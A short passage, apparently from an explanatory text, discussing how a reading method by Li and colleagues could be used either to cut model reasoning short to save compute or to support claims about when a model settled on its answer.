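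The reading that Li and colleagues use could serve either purpose. A company might use it to cut reasoning short and save computing time, and would only need to measure how often the shortened run gives the same answer as the full one. Readings that came several steps late would still save some computing time, but they would undermine a claim about when the model settled on its answer.
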